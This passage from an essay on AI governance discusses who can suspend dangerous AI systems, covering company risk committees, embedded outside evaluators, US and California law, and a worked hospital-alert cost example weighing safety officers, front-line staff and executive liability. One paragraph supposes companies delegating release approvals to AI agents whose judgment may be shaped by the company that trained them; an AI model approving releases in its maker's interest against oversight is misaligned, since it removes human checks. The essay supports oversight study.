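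A company that adopted the best governance practices found across the 12 would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent, so much of what is missing already exists elsewhere in the industry. But G42, the only company with a formal risk committee of managers, is not one of the leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the leading group may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

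The people who make these decisions may also come under more pressure as other work speeds up. According to Pistillo and colleagues, senior staff and committees still decide whether to release a model, but each human approval holds up more work as AI agents take over the surrounding steps. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start delegating some approvals to agents. An agent would not fear for its job, but the company that wants the release would have trained it, and it might not be reliable.

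### Outside evaluators and legal duties

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. *The Law of Stop* recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed his company to the arrangement.

Embedded evaluators could report to someone outside the company and have far better information than an auditor who reads an annual summary. But the commitment is voluntary, so a company could later restrict their access or remove them. Perez points out that the proposal deals with the pace of AI development and leaves open who may stop a system that is already running. An evaluator who finds a serious problem may therefore have to persuade the same executives who wanted the system. Publishing the findings might help, but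 none of the 12 companies' policies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A right to publish without the company's permission would give evaluators some influence even without a veto.

US law does little to fill the gap. A June 2026 executive order on AI expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models. State laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but do not give anyone the power to stop a running system. Under such a law, a company could have to disclose that nobody was responsible for suspending a dangerous model, but the law would not assign that responsibility to anyone.

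California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published safety policy. This makes a firm promise more valuable but gives companies a reason to write vague ones, because a company that says it "may" pause can continue without violating its policy. Informal pressure can achieve more. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, although their agreements were voluntary. But the delay depended on officials choosing to ask, and an evaluator inside OpenAI would not have the same influence.

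### Objections to a separate authority

A common objection to an independent safety authority is that people outside an operation do not understand it. An impartial but badly informed decision can be worse than a biased one made by someone who knows the work.

Suppose staff in a hospital group question the alert 100 times a year, and the alert is dangerous in 10 of those cases. As in the suspension example, leaving a dangerous alert on for a month costs $1.1 million more than replacing it with manual checks. A needless stop costs $100,000. The head of inpatient services recognises every dangerous case but stops the alert only in the worst three. Leaving it on in the other seven costs 7 × $1.1 million = $7.7 million. A safety officer at headquarters would stop it in six of the dangerous cases and also in 12 cases where it was sound, which would cost 4 × $1.1 million + 12 × $100,000 = $5.6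 million. The safety officer's decisions cost less here, but they would cost more than the head's if a needless stop cost more than $275,000.

The best response is to give her better information. If she could read the patient charts and talk to the nurses, she might stop the alert in nine of the dangerous cases and only four of the sound ones, reducing the cost to $1.5 million. She could spend part of each week on the wards without reporting to anyone who runs them. She might come to share the ward managers' priorities, so her next job should not depend on those managers.

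A separate authority can also slow decisions, just as an overloaded committee delays pilot projects, although it causes less delay if it only stops systems already in use. In the bank study, a rise of one standard deviation in the risk management index was associated with a return on assets about 16 per cent above the average. The same doubts about cause apply here, but stronger risk management does not seem to have made those banks less profitable.

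Managers may feel less responsible for safety if somebody else has the final say. Suppose the head of inpatient services would find 80 per cent of dangerous faults by herself. The hospital appoints a safety officer who finds half, and the manager relaxes and finds only 40 per cent. If their checks are independent, together they find 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 70 per cent, down from 80. To avoid this, the hospital should keep the manager answerable for the alert even after the safety officer has approved it, and treat approval as meaning only that the officer found no reason to refuse.

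An authority can also weaken over time without losing any formal power. Its staff get to know the people they regulate, and some hope to work for them. After several years without an accident, each refusal seems harder to justify. A safety officer would have less to gain from being agreeable if she served a fixed term and could not move straight to a project she had approved. The hospital's board could also ask an outsider to review each year how many of her refusals managers had reversed and how many dangerous systems she had allowed. But fixed terms could mean frequent changes of staff, which would waste the expertise an authority needs.

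### Front-line authority and executive liability

Letting front-line staff stop a system avoids much of the distance problem, since a nurse can see that a patient is deteriorating and act within minutes. But the nurse usually works for the manager who wants the alert running, and research on stop-work policies suggests that written permission helps little without support from managers and colleagues. The nurse also sees only one ward. Front-line authority is therefore better suited to short local stops than to decisions about a model fault that could affect every ward.

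Making executives personally liable leaves the decision with them but gives them more to lose. It could persuade an executive to pay for monitoring and a working fallback, which neither a nurse nor a safety officer can usually fund. However, an executive cannot lose more money than she has. Suppose a failure would cost $50 million and has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. If she has $2 million, her expected loss is at most $60,000 a month. If she cares only about money, she will still keep the alert running when stopping it would cost her a $100,000 bonus. The threat of prison might affect her more, but a court would first have to establish what she knew.

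If executives are liable only for problems they knew about, they may also avoid asking about them, an incentive that Owens and colleagues suspected in hospitals. A law could instead penalise an executive for failing to monitor a system, or for reversing a safety officer's refusal without giving written reasons. A prosecutor could prove either offence without showing that the alert caused a particular death.

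The three approaches can be combined. The nurse in charge could switch her ward to manual checks for a shift, the safety officer could extend the stop to the whole hospital, and an executive who wanted to overrule the officer would have to sign to accept the risk. A small hospital with one data analyst could not give a safety officer her own staff, and everyone she might refuse would be a close colleague. It could share an officer with several neighbouring hospitals, provided they paid her through a common fund that no single hospital could withdraw from after a refusal.
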